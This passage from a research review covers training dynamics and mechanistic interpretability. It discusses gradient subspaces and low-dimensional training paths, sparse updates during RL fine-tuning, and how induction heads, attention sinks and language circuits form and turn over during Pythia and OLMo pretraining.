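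In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) rescaled the dominant and bulk parts separately. Enlarging the dominant part caused more spikes in the loss and hardly changed the speed of learning. Tripling the bulk part made learning much faster, but tripling both made training diverge. A method based on these results pretrained two small language models roughly twice as fast as AdamW.

### Why the gradient points across the valley

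A loss surface shaped like a long valley with steep sides would explain these results. Song and colleagues illustrate it with two parameters:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The gradient is (1000x, y). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 it is (10, 0.5), which points almost straight across the valley. But y accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175 at that point, and x for only 0.05, so most of the remaining improvement lies along the valley floor, where the slope is gentle.

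Noise from the batches stops x from settling at zero. In the example, each step uses one of two batches at random, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy. With a step size of 0.0001, the update to x is

x_new = 0.9x ± 0.01y

The first term pulls x back towards the valley floor and the second pushes it to one side. These effects balance when x is typically about 0.023y, which makes the gradient across the valley about 23 times as large as the gradient along it. This ratio doesn't change as y shrinks, so the dominant share stays close to 1. Steps along x alone never change y, so they cannot bring the loss below ½y². If training moves only along y, each step shrinks y by 0.01%, leaving it at 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps.

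Real networks behaved as in this example. When Song and colleagues removed batch noise by switching from batches to the full dataset, the dominant part of the gradient almost vanished. It returned as soon as they switched back. Yet training followed nearly the same path with and without the noise.

Large step sizes can cause oscillation even without noise. Along a direction with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. When λ reaches 2/η, this factor is −1, so each step lands the same distance away on the other side. Full-batch training with a large step size tends to raise the curvature to about this level and keep it there. Dominant steps also failed to reduce the loss under these conditions. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* that, for quadratic losses whose dominant curvatures are far enough above the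 others, some step sizes make dominant steps raise the loss while bulk steps lower it.

Adam already shifts movement towards the bulk. Song and colleagues found that, with Adam and momentum, a small transformer's weights moved an average of 2.66 per unit of gradient in the bulk and 0.0004 in the dominant subspace. The gradient's direction is therefore a particularly poor guide to how such a network's weights will move.

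### A different subspace with the same name

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, use "bulk" for a different subspace, so their finding that a network could not learn in the bulk only appears to contradict these results. They calculated how a small change in each starting weight affects every final weight, which gives a matrix called the training Jacobian. Its singular values show how much training magnifies or shrinks such changes, and a value of 1 means a change keeps its size.

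The training Jacobian describes how small changes to a network's initial parameters affect its parameters after training. In a network with 4,810 parameters that learned to read handwritten digits, Belrose and Scherlis found that about 3,000 of the Jacobian's singular values were almost exactly 1. Training left changes along the corresponding directions, called the bulk, nearly the same in size and direction. When they confined training to the bulk, the network made no progress, and when they excluded the bulk, it learned about as well as usual.

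A third parameter, z, makes the difference clear. Suppose that the valley's loss does not depend on z at all, and that training without batch noise takes 10,000 steps of size 0.0001:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of a starting change that survives training | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Subspace in Song and colleagues | dominant | bulk | bulk |
| Subspace in Belrose and Scherlis | outside the bulk | outside the bulk | bulk |

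Most of the learning happens along y, which is in the first bulk but not the second. Both experiments therefore give the result expected from the valley.

The Jacobian also suggests why training barely moves the parameters in so many directions. Changes in those directions hardly affected the network's outputs on ordinary test digits, although they did affect its outputs on white noise. The bulk was similar across random seeds and between networks trained on real and shuffled labels, but training on white noise produced almost no bulk. The images therefore largely determine which directions training leaves almost unchanged. About 1,800 directions lie outside the bulk, far more than the ten in the dominant subspace, but Belrose and Scherlis could train the network effectively in about 300 of those 1,800.

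### Paths in modular arithmetic

Researchers can also find directions from the training path itself, by treating saved checkpoints as points in parameter space and finding the directions in which they vary most. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, did this for attention-only transformers trained to find marked numbers in a 32-token sequence and compute their modular sum.

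Each attention matrix had 16,384 entries, but within the first 20–30% of training, three or four directions accounted for 90% of the variation along its path. Xu calls the subspace spanned by these directions an "execution manifold". Runs with different random seeds produced subspaces of similar dimension but different orientations.

A low-dimensional training path is less surprising than it sounds, because even a long random walk through a space of very many dimensions varies mostly along a few directions. This happens because each position is the sum of all the earlier steps. The nth direction accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variation, so the first six account for 90%. When Xu added MLP layers, which nearly all language models have, the training path was no longer low-dimensional.

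The spacing of the checkpoints affects which directions appear. In the valley example, 30 consecutive steps would spread mainly along x, which swings from side to side. Zhou and colleagues use this effect to find the dominant directions from a short run of recent updates. Checkpoints thousands of steps apart would spread mainly along y, which drifts steadily. A path seen over a whole training run can therefore be low-dimensional and still lie mostly outside the dominant subspace.

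### Few path directions, full-rank matrices

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, tested whether a few directions of the training path are enough to rebuild a trained network. Transformers with up to 2.2 million parameters learned addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97. The tasks shared every layer except the output heads. Xu kept only the part of the layers' total weight change that lay along the directions in which the path varied most, and left the output heads and token embeddings at their trained values.

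Two to six directions recovered 95% of the original accuracy in all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Recovering 99% took 3 to 16 directions in 13 combinations and more than 30 in the other two. By contrast, when Xu reduced the change in each weight matrix to its 64 strongest directions, average accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%. The networks generally needed 80 to 100 or more directions per matrix.

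A training path can be low-dimensional even when the change in each weight matrix has full rank, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every parameter. If weight decay shrinks all the starting weights by the same factor, the network moves in a straight line, so one number gives its position. But the change in each matrix is a multiple of its random starting matrix, which has full rank.

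This may also account for part of the second finding. Xu measured the rank of the change in each matrix, not the rank of the final matrix. Even at its weakest setting, weight decay alone would have shrunk the smallest model's starting weights to less than a millionth of their original size by the time the model generalised. The total change therefore includes the removal of a full-rank random matrix. Keeping only 64 directions of the change leaves some of that random matrix in the weights, which could ruin the model's answers even if the trained weights have low rank. Mehendale and Chopra, who saw effective rank fall during grokking, measured the weights themselves, so their result is compatible with Xu's.

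The two to six directions are also not a short description of the algorithm. Each direction has one number for every parameter it rebuilds, and Xu obtained it from the run's own checkpoints. A single direction would rebuild any network perfectly if it pointed from the starting weights to the final ones.

### Updates after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate existing answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In on-policy distillation, it also generates its own answers, but a stronger model supplies a target for every token.

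Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared distillation with supervised and reinforcement training on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. At each checkpoint, they found the 16 strongest input directions of the total change in each weight matrix since training began. With distillation, these directions already matched the final 16 at the first checkpoint measured, whereas with the other two methods they approached the final 16 more gradually. The distillation run lasted 299 steps, with a checkpoint every 64, so the match could have arisen at any point in roughly the first fifth of training.

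Shen and colleagues then took the 16 directions from about 20% of the way through training and confined all later updates to them. Distillation worked as well as before, but supervised fine-tuning got worse. Unlike the dominant subspace, this early subspace supports learning, probably because movements back and forth across a valley cancel out in the cumulative change. The subspace is still large, since 16 input directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows leave 65,536 numbers free to vary. The two methods also started from different models, supervised training from the pretrained model and distillation from the result of that supervised training.

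Reinforcement learning seems to leave most parameters unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it changed only 5–30% of them across seven algorithms and ten models, but that the changes to almost every matrix had nearly full rank. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. In the runs by Shen and colleagues, 77% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, 52% after distillation and 8% after supervised fine-tuning.

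Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Language models commonly use bf16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. This takes roughly 80 typical Adam steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000001, which Shen and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

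Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights as well. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares the two copies in a 30-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. At each update, fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights did. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites an experiment in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers eliminated the sparsity. According to *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), plain gradient descent changes even fewer weights than the AdamW optimiser and performs competitively.

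Rounding affects the model's behaviour because the model computes its answers with the 16-bit weights. Changes hidden by rounding make no difference until enough of them accumulate. But the share of weights that change depends on the size of the updates as well as where they fall, so a small share does not show that reinforcement learning acts on a small circuit.

### Path directions and circuit components

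A low-dimensional path shows that many parameters change together in nearly fixed proportions, but it does not identify the components that carry out a function. In the networks that learned three tasks, removing any one of the first three path directions reduced performance on all three. Xu found much more selective directions using the gradients of each task's own loss. Removing ten of the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and on the other tasks by at most about one point.

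A network can also switch completely from one circuit to another while its parameters follow a simple path. If one attention head's weights shrink in proportion as another's grow, the parameters move along a single direction throughout the switch. When a new path direction appears, some parameters have begun to change in different proportions, so a researcher has reason to repeat the circuit search and ablation tests at the checkpoints before and after it.

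## Induction heads: early appearance and later replacement

Language models learn early in training to continue a pattern that has already occurred in a text. They keep this ability, but the attention heads that perform it can change long afterwards.

### The computation in two steps

After the tokens "a b c a b", an induction circuit predicts "c". As Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Survives the Reset*, this takes two heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head attends one step back and adds the identity of the token there to the residual stream:

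| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Added by the previous-token head | none | a | b | c | a |

In a later layer, the induction head compares the token at position 5, "b", with the bottom row. The match is at position 3, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, "c", to the output. Neither step depends on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for induction heads with random tokens.

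### When the heads form

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly, at about the same time as a bump in the loss curve and a jump in in-context learning. In-context learning is the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

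The timing turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the step U at which the heads begin to form depends on the number of sequences in a batch, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C:

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. The timing did not differ significantly across model sizes from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and it was nearly the same across three random seeds.

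Induction heads also need training data in which copying helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from English word-pair statistics and varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it each time. When 10% of tokens completed such a recurrence, induction heads formed unless the reliability was 20% or lower. At a reliability of 10% they never formed, however common the recurrences were.

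*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. The loss fell as these three grew. Training only these three produced much the same loss curve, so the head did not need the other 16.

### Three models of about a billion parameters

Xu tracked induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, screening every head at each checkpoint and counting those with a selectivity of at least 50. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine each for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and eight for OLMoE.

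| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the final circuit | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-thirds of them pass the screen | 6 billion tokens | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| Share of training by then | 2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All of them pass | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |

The percentages partly reflect the length of each run, since Pythia 1B trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 1B. The dates are also upper limits. When Xu calibrated the screen on other Pythia 1B checkpoints, the best induction head already scored 125 at 2.1 billion tokens.

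### A rise in dimension before the head specialises

Xu also tracked the number of directions in each head's outputs, measured by the exponential entropy of the normalised squared singular values. In the head that became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the count jumped long before the screen detected induction:

| Tokens (billions) | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 6.3 | 21 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
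| Directions in use | 2.6 | 27.4 | 13.2 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 28.3 |
| Induction selectivity | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 172 | 151 | 182 |

This early signal is a rise in dimension, whereas in the grokking experiments the entropy of the activations fell as the network came to generalise. The two results are compatible because an induction head has to write a different vector for each token it copies, while modular addition requires only a few sine and cosine waves.

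The rise in the count does not show which function is forming. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head's attention to the induction target was only a fifth of its average attention to other positions. The count also rises in heads that go on to attend mainly to the first token. All ten final induction heads in the three models showed a raised count by the checkpoint at which they passed the screen, but Xu chose these heads because they had become induction heads, so the result gives no false-alarm rate.

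The lead may also be shorter than it looks. If this was the head that scored 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, the signal came about a quarter of the way to that point, rather than a twelfth of the way to 6.3 billion tokens.

The same pattern appeared only weakly in the weights. Across all 640 heads in the final models, the count had a rank correlation of 0.32 with how evenly the singular values of a head's output matrix were spread. No measure of the weights' singular values predicted induction selectivity well.

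### Early recovery and later turnover

The fact that most final heads appear early does not mean that most early heads last. Xu compared the first set of heads to pass the screen with the final set, using the Jaccard index:

J = heads in both sets ÷ heads in either set

Suppose that heads A, B, C, D and E pass early, and that A, B and F pass at the end. Two heads are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the Jaccard index J is 2/6, or 0.33. The recovery rate, which is the share of final heads that had already passed early, is 2/3, or 67%. It is higher because it leaves out C, D and E, which the Jaccard index counts even though they no longer pass at the end.

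Xu's figures for Pythia 1B fit this example. The model had at least five induction heads at 6 billion tokens and three at the end of training, with an overlap of 0.33. The overlap was also 0.33 in OLMo 1B and was 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the threshold varied from 30 to 100.

The same overlap can arise without any replacement. OLMo 1B lost no induction heads, so its score of 0.33 means it started with one of its three final heads and gained two. The other two models did lose strong heads. OLMoE's two most selective early heads lost the pattern almost completely, while another head rose from 25 to 165. Each model comes from a single training run, and another run would probably lose and gain different heads.

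### Heads that become attention sinks

Many heads that stop doing induction become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as an outlet for this surplus attention. It also cites evidence that many sink heads contribute little to particular tasks, although removing the first token can badly damage a model that relies on it.

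Sinks spread much later than induction heads form. Xu found that sinks made up half of all heads at 264 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 419 billion in OLMoE. Each of these models already had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens. By the end of training, sinks made up 58% of heads in Pythia 1B, 81% in OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE. They appeared first in the middle layers, and none formed in the first two. Every head that became a sink remained one at all later checkpoints, whereas some induction heads were replaced.

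Design choices affect how strongly attention sinks form. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that fewer, wider heads produce stronger sinks when total attention capacity stays the same. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a learned gate on the attention output greatly weakened sinks in models with Pythia 410M's architecture.

### Which former induction heads still matter

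A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu therefore zeroed groups of heads and measured the change in accuracy on the artificial induction task:

| Heads zeroed | What they attend to at the end | Change when the circuit formed (points) | Change at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: three early heads that dropped out | first token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: final circuit | token to copy | not reported | −3.8 |
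| OLMoE: all early heads that dropped out | mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these heads | first token | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: another of these heads | earlier copy of the current token | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | token to copy | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The Pythia 1B result is good evidence of turnover. The three early heads mattered when the circuit formed, but by the end of training, removing them did no more harm than removing random heads from the same layers.

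In OLMoE, removing the head that became a sink no longer lowered accuracy, but removing the one that came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token still did. The head that never passed the induction screen, but whose removal lowered accuracy, attended to this earlier copy throughout training. Xu concludes that finding the earlier copy is part of the induction circuit. The two-step computation above does not need such a head, so OLMoE may also use another method, such as finding the earlier "b" and then moving one position forward.

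The evidence for these two outcomes is thin. Only OLMoE had heads that moved to the earlier copy, and no ablation of its individual heads is reported from the time the circuit formed. The largest possible ablation effect also shrank during training. Accuracy on this task must have been above 10% when the circuits formed but was only 4–5% at the end, so no ablation could then lower it by more than that. Xu describes the ability as stable while its heads change, but the ability also weakened on random tokens.

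### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Some induction heads become function-vector heads, which have a more general role. In a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the examples show a task, and function-vector heads carry a summary of that task to the point where the model answers. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how far this restores the correct answer.

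Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of the final function-vector heads had scored highly for induction early in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No final induction head had previously been a strong function-vector head.

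They also ablated each kind of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt the ability to learn a task from examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. But on the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Whether induction heads drive in-context learning therefore depends on how researchers measure that learning.

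Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations for the change of role. A head may first learn induction as a step towards a more useful function and then abandon it, although this does not explain the function-vector heads that never scored highly for induction. Alternatively, a head may keep both functions, and its induction score may fall only because its attention serves several purposes. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of removing function-vector heads that have little induction behaviour. A more direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear.

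Xu's ablations tested only induction on random tokens. Because a head may change role, one whose ablation did not affect that task could still carry function vectors on ordinary prompts.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues found the same order of appearance and the same split between the two measures in newer models of up to 3 billion parameters. One model began with four layers and grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the final model descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication, so early heads can also multiply.

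Kapl and colleagues also trained small models on an image task that they could solve either by using examples in the prompt or by memorising labels. The models' accuracy when relying on the examples rose early, then declined as they memorised the labels. This differs from turnover because the ability faded, rather than persisting while its components changed.

### Timing and position across seeds

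When these heads form varies much less between training runs than where they form. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged around step 1,000 in every size, and their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. But their positions varied between seeds. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

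In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads of every kind in 26 model designs, with up to 50 training runs per design. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.7 in a middle layer. The residual stream was more consistent between runs than the heads that write to it, although Bali and colleagues used a different similarity score for it. One would expect this pattern if different heads can supply much the same information.

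### A circuit that survives a partial reset

Circuits formed early in training can determine where later ones form. Fittschen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter transformer on up to 100 million words, then reset its token embeddings, output layer and tokeniser. They kept the rest of the model, which they call the donor, and trained it on new English text. When the donor had been trained on English, induction heads formed in almost the same places across three seeds (average Jaccard index 0.83). When the three seeds shared the same random starting weights instead of a donor, the index was 0.00, so the starting weights alone did not determine the positions.

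The donor also gave the model a head start. After 10 million words of the second stage, the best English donor had lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 45%. To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers copied them into an otherwise random network, or re-randomised them in the donor, and trained for 30 million words:

| Parts | Share of the gain when copied | Share left when re-randomised |
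|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six heads depend on the first layer partly because its MLP adds the same vector at every position. A previous-token head can use this constant vector to attend by position alone. When the researchers replaced the MLP's output with its average, the previous-token head and the induction head they tested both still worked.

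Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the donor but none of its weights. The result matched the full donor, with a perplexity of 70.5 against 70.9, while a random start gave 88.4. The early benefit therefore came from the circuit's function, not from knowledge of English stored in the donor's weights.

The advantage shrank once networks without a donor had formed their own induction heads, which happened between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words it was only about 1%. The comparison of head positions covers a second stage of about 140 million tokens, but Pythia 1B lost its early heads somewhere between 6 and 300 billion tokens. The experiment therefore does not show whether an inherited circuit would persist through a long training run.

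## How language circuits change while accuracy stays steady

Researchers have followed circuits for grammar, names and number comparison through pretraining. As with induction, the components of several of these circuits kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off.

"Change" can mean three things here. Take a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. If it uses 500 neurons to do this at first and 30 later, the circuit has sparsified. If one attention head takes over another's function, the circuit has undergone turnover. If the model first matched the verb to the nearest noun and later to the subject, its algorithm has changed. A circuit can sparsify or turn over while the algorithm stays the same, so evidence of one kind of change is not evidence of another.

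### A stable algorithm with changing heads

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues published the first broad study of this question in language models. They followed circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was indirect-object identification, in which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The others were subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

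The heads in these circuits changed while performance stayed roughly level. In Pythia 160M, a head in layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it.

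To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished models identify the indirect object. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John". The last group either copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of "John". At each checkpoint they tested, the researchers identified the heads of each type afresh and calculated, for each of these steps,

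share = effect of ablating heads of the known types ÷ effect of ablating all heads that feed the step

If ablating every head that feeds a step lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 2, and ablating only the known types lowered it by 1.5, the known types would account for 75% of the effect. This share would fall if the model switched to another kind of head. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly level, above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the other two.

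This is good evidence that the broad algorithm survived turnover, but only for one task and only for the period after all the types of head had appeared. Up to half of the effect at the earlier steps came from heads of unknown type, so a change among those heads could have gone unnoticed.

Tigges and colleagues found that circuits did not generally become sparser. Some stayed the same size and others fluctuated, with no clear pattern by model or task. However, they counted whole attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block counts as one component whether the task depends on 500 of its neurons or on five, so this method would miss sparsification inside a block.

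### Fewer neurons for agreement

Yao and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement inside the blocks of Pythia 1B and of ten Pythia 410M training runs that differed in random seed. Their prompts were pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to find components and another 192 to test them. A model scored a point only if it preferred the right verb for both prompts in a pair, so one that always chose the singular verb would score zero.

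At step 512 the models did almost exactly that, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, median accuracy across the 410M seeds was 96.9%, and Pythia 1B had reached 99.0%. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 91.7% and 94.8% respectively by the end of training. The remaining errors occurred when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject.

To measure the circuit's size, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position afresh at each checkpoint. Their measure, k50, is the number of top-ranked neurons at which necessity and sufficiency both reach 50%:

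| Step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia 410M, median of eight seeds | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most of the fall in set size came after the models had learned the task. In Pythia 1B, the smaller sets consisted mostly of neurons from the larger ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. In the 410M seeds, new neurons also replaced some of the old ones early on. In the eight seeds used to calculate the median, only 43–73% of the neurons in the set at step 5,000 had been in the larger set at step 2,000.

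Seeds 2 and 9 were exceptions to the median trend. Their k50 fell to 23 and 24, respectively, then more than doubled by the end of training. They also finished with the weakest leading attention heads of the ten seeds, scoring 34% and 32% on the measure described below. Their circuits therefore seem to have spread out again late in training, although there was no visible sign of a problem.

Loss spiked suddenly in two runs, seed 3 around step 83,000 and seed 4 around step 123,000, and their neuron counts rebounded at those points. Seed 3 kept its ability to make verbs agree, but none of its 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it with 255 neurons, only one of which had been among its 35 at step 50,000. Only seed 3 had time to sparsify again before training ended. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of a general pressure to sparsify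 once a model has learned agreement, but that interpretation is based on two runs.

### One head takes over from two

The circuit also has to carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues tested every attention head at that position and scored each by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. Three heads mattered in Pythia 1B, whose layers they number from 0 to 15:

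| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 48% | not in the top five |
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | not in the top five |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

This turnover was clear and gradual. In the smaller 410M model, the set of three highest-scoring heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in all ten seeds. The leading head changed in six of the ten, including both seeds with loss spikes. Three of those six changes moved the function to an earlier layer, as in Pythia 1B.

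As the heads in Pythia 1B's circuit changed, many neurons at the subject stayed in the circuit but came to affect the output through different heads. Yao and colleagues patched one neuron at a time and measured how far this shifted the model towards the other verb. They then repeated the patch while holding a head's signal from the neuron's position fixed. If a neuron shifted the model 4% of the way to the other verb, but only 1% with a head blocked, then 3 percentage points of its effect passed through that head. Early in training, the most important neurons acted mainly through head 7 in layer 15. At intermediate checkpoints, many acted through both that head and the layer 13 head, and by the end most acted through the layer 13 head.

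### What the finished agreement circuit does

The 18 neurons and one head in the final Pythia 1B circuit have different roles. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 act at the subject. Their average activations are between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns, but close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns. The circuit thus marks the plural and uses the singular as the default, which is consistent with the models always choosing singular verbs before they learned agreement.

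The layer 13 head then carries the signal to the verb's position. Yao and colleagues used DAS to show that a single direction in the head's output accounts for almost all of its effect. They measured this in the finished model, so it is unknown whether the early heads also relied on a single direction.

The other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, turn the signal into a choice of verb. Three increase the model's preference for the correct verb and five reduce it. Ablating those five together increases that preference by about 25%.

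The circuit also works on sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%, close to the original results. But sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", possibly because the neurons that determine the verb work only directly after a noun.

Whether the algorithm changed depends on how finely one describes it. In outline, the model followed the same steps early and late in training: it detected the subject's number, moved it to the verb's position and chose a verb. But layer 15 is the last layer, so the output of a head there gets no further processing, while two more layers can process the output of a head in layer 13. The early heads also read almost entirely from the subject, whereas by the end the layer 13 head drew about half as much of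 its effect from the preposition as from the subject, so the number signal was also passing through an intermediate word. The model seems to have added stages to the computation as well as replacing a head.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the diffuse early circuit acts as a scaffold for the later one, but they did not test this.

### A task that gets worse before it gets better

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a clearer change of algorithm, but in a period when accuracy changed considerably. They studied indirect-object identification during the first few thousand training steps, before the period in which Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm. They measured which of the two names the model preferred. The Pythia models started near 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, then fell well below it before recovering.

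In Pythia 160M, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000, when the model chose correctly on 31.7% of prompts. The repeated name was about twice as probable as the correct one. Over the same period, the model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The overall loss therefore did not show that this ability was getting worse.

The dip appeared in all nine retrained versions of Pythia 160M that Dahiya and Blondin tested, with an average minimum of 27.7%. It also appeared with new names and sentence patterns. At the minimum, the most probable next token was neither name on almost 99% of prompts. The dip is therefore a reversal in a weak preference between two names, and the model would rarely have answered with the wrong name.

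Dahiya and Blondin next disrupted the model's activations at the second mention of the repeated name. They measured the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct name's probability to the repeated name's. At the minimum, the disruption raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. At the end of training, the same disruption lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33. The activations at this position thus hurt the model's choice early on but later became essential to it. The effects of disrupting activations at the first mention, the other name or a nearby word never changed sign.

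Replacing the activations at the second mention with random ones of the same size produced almost the same reversal as replacing them with activations from another prompt. The reversal therefore comes from removing the original information rather than from what replaced it. But the test replaces everything stored at that position, so it cannot show which information changed its role.

Dahiya and Blondin next identified two processes that develop at different times. Early on, a group of heads copies the repeated name to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with the heads' average outputs on prompts without a repeated name, the preference for the correct name improved in all three main models. When they changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the new name, which shows that these heads copy whatever name is there.

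A head that suppresses the repeated name becomes active later. In Pythia 160M, this head gave the second mention 0.9% of its attention at the minimum, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end. Dahiya and Blondin also took the head's final weights and put them into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged:

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
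| Accuracy at that checkpoint with the head's final weights | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Share of the later improvement in logit difference recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Final accuracy with the head's output replaced by its average | 78% | 90% | 99% |

One head's later training is therefore enough to reverse the early preference on most prompts. But the finished models still choose well without it, so other components must contribute to the recovery.

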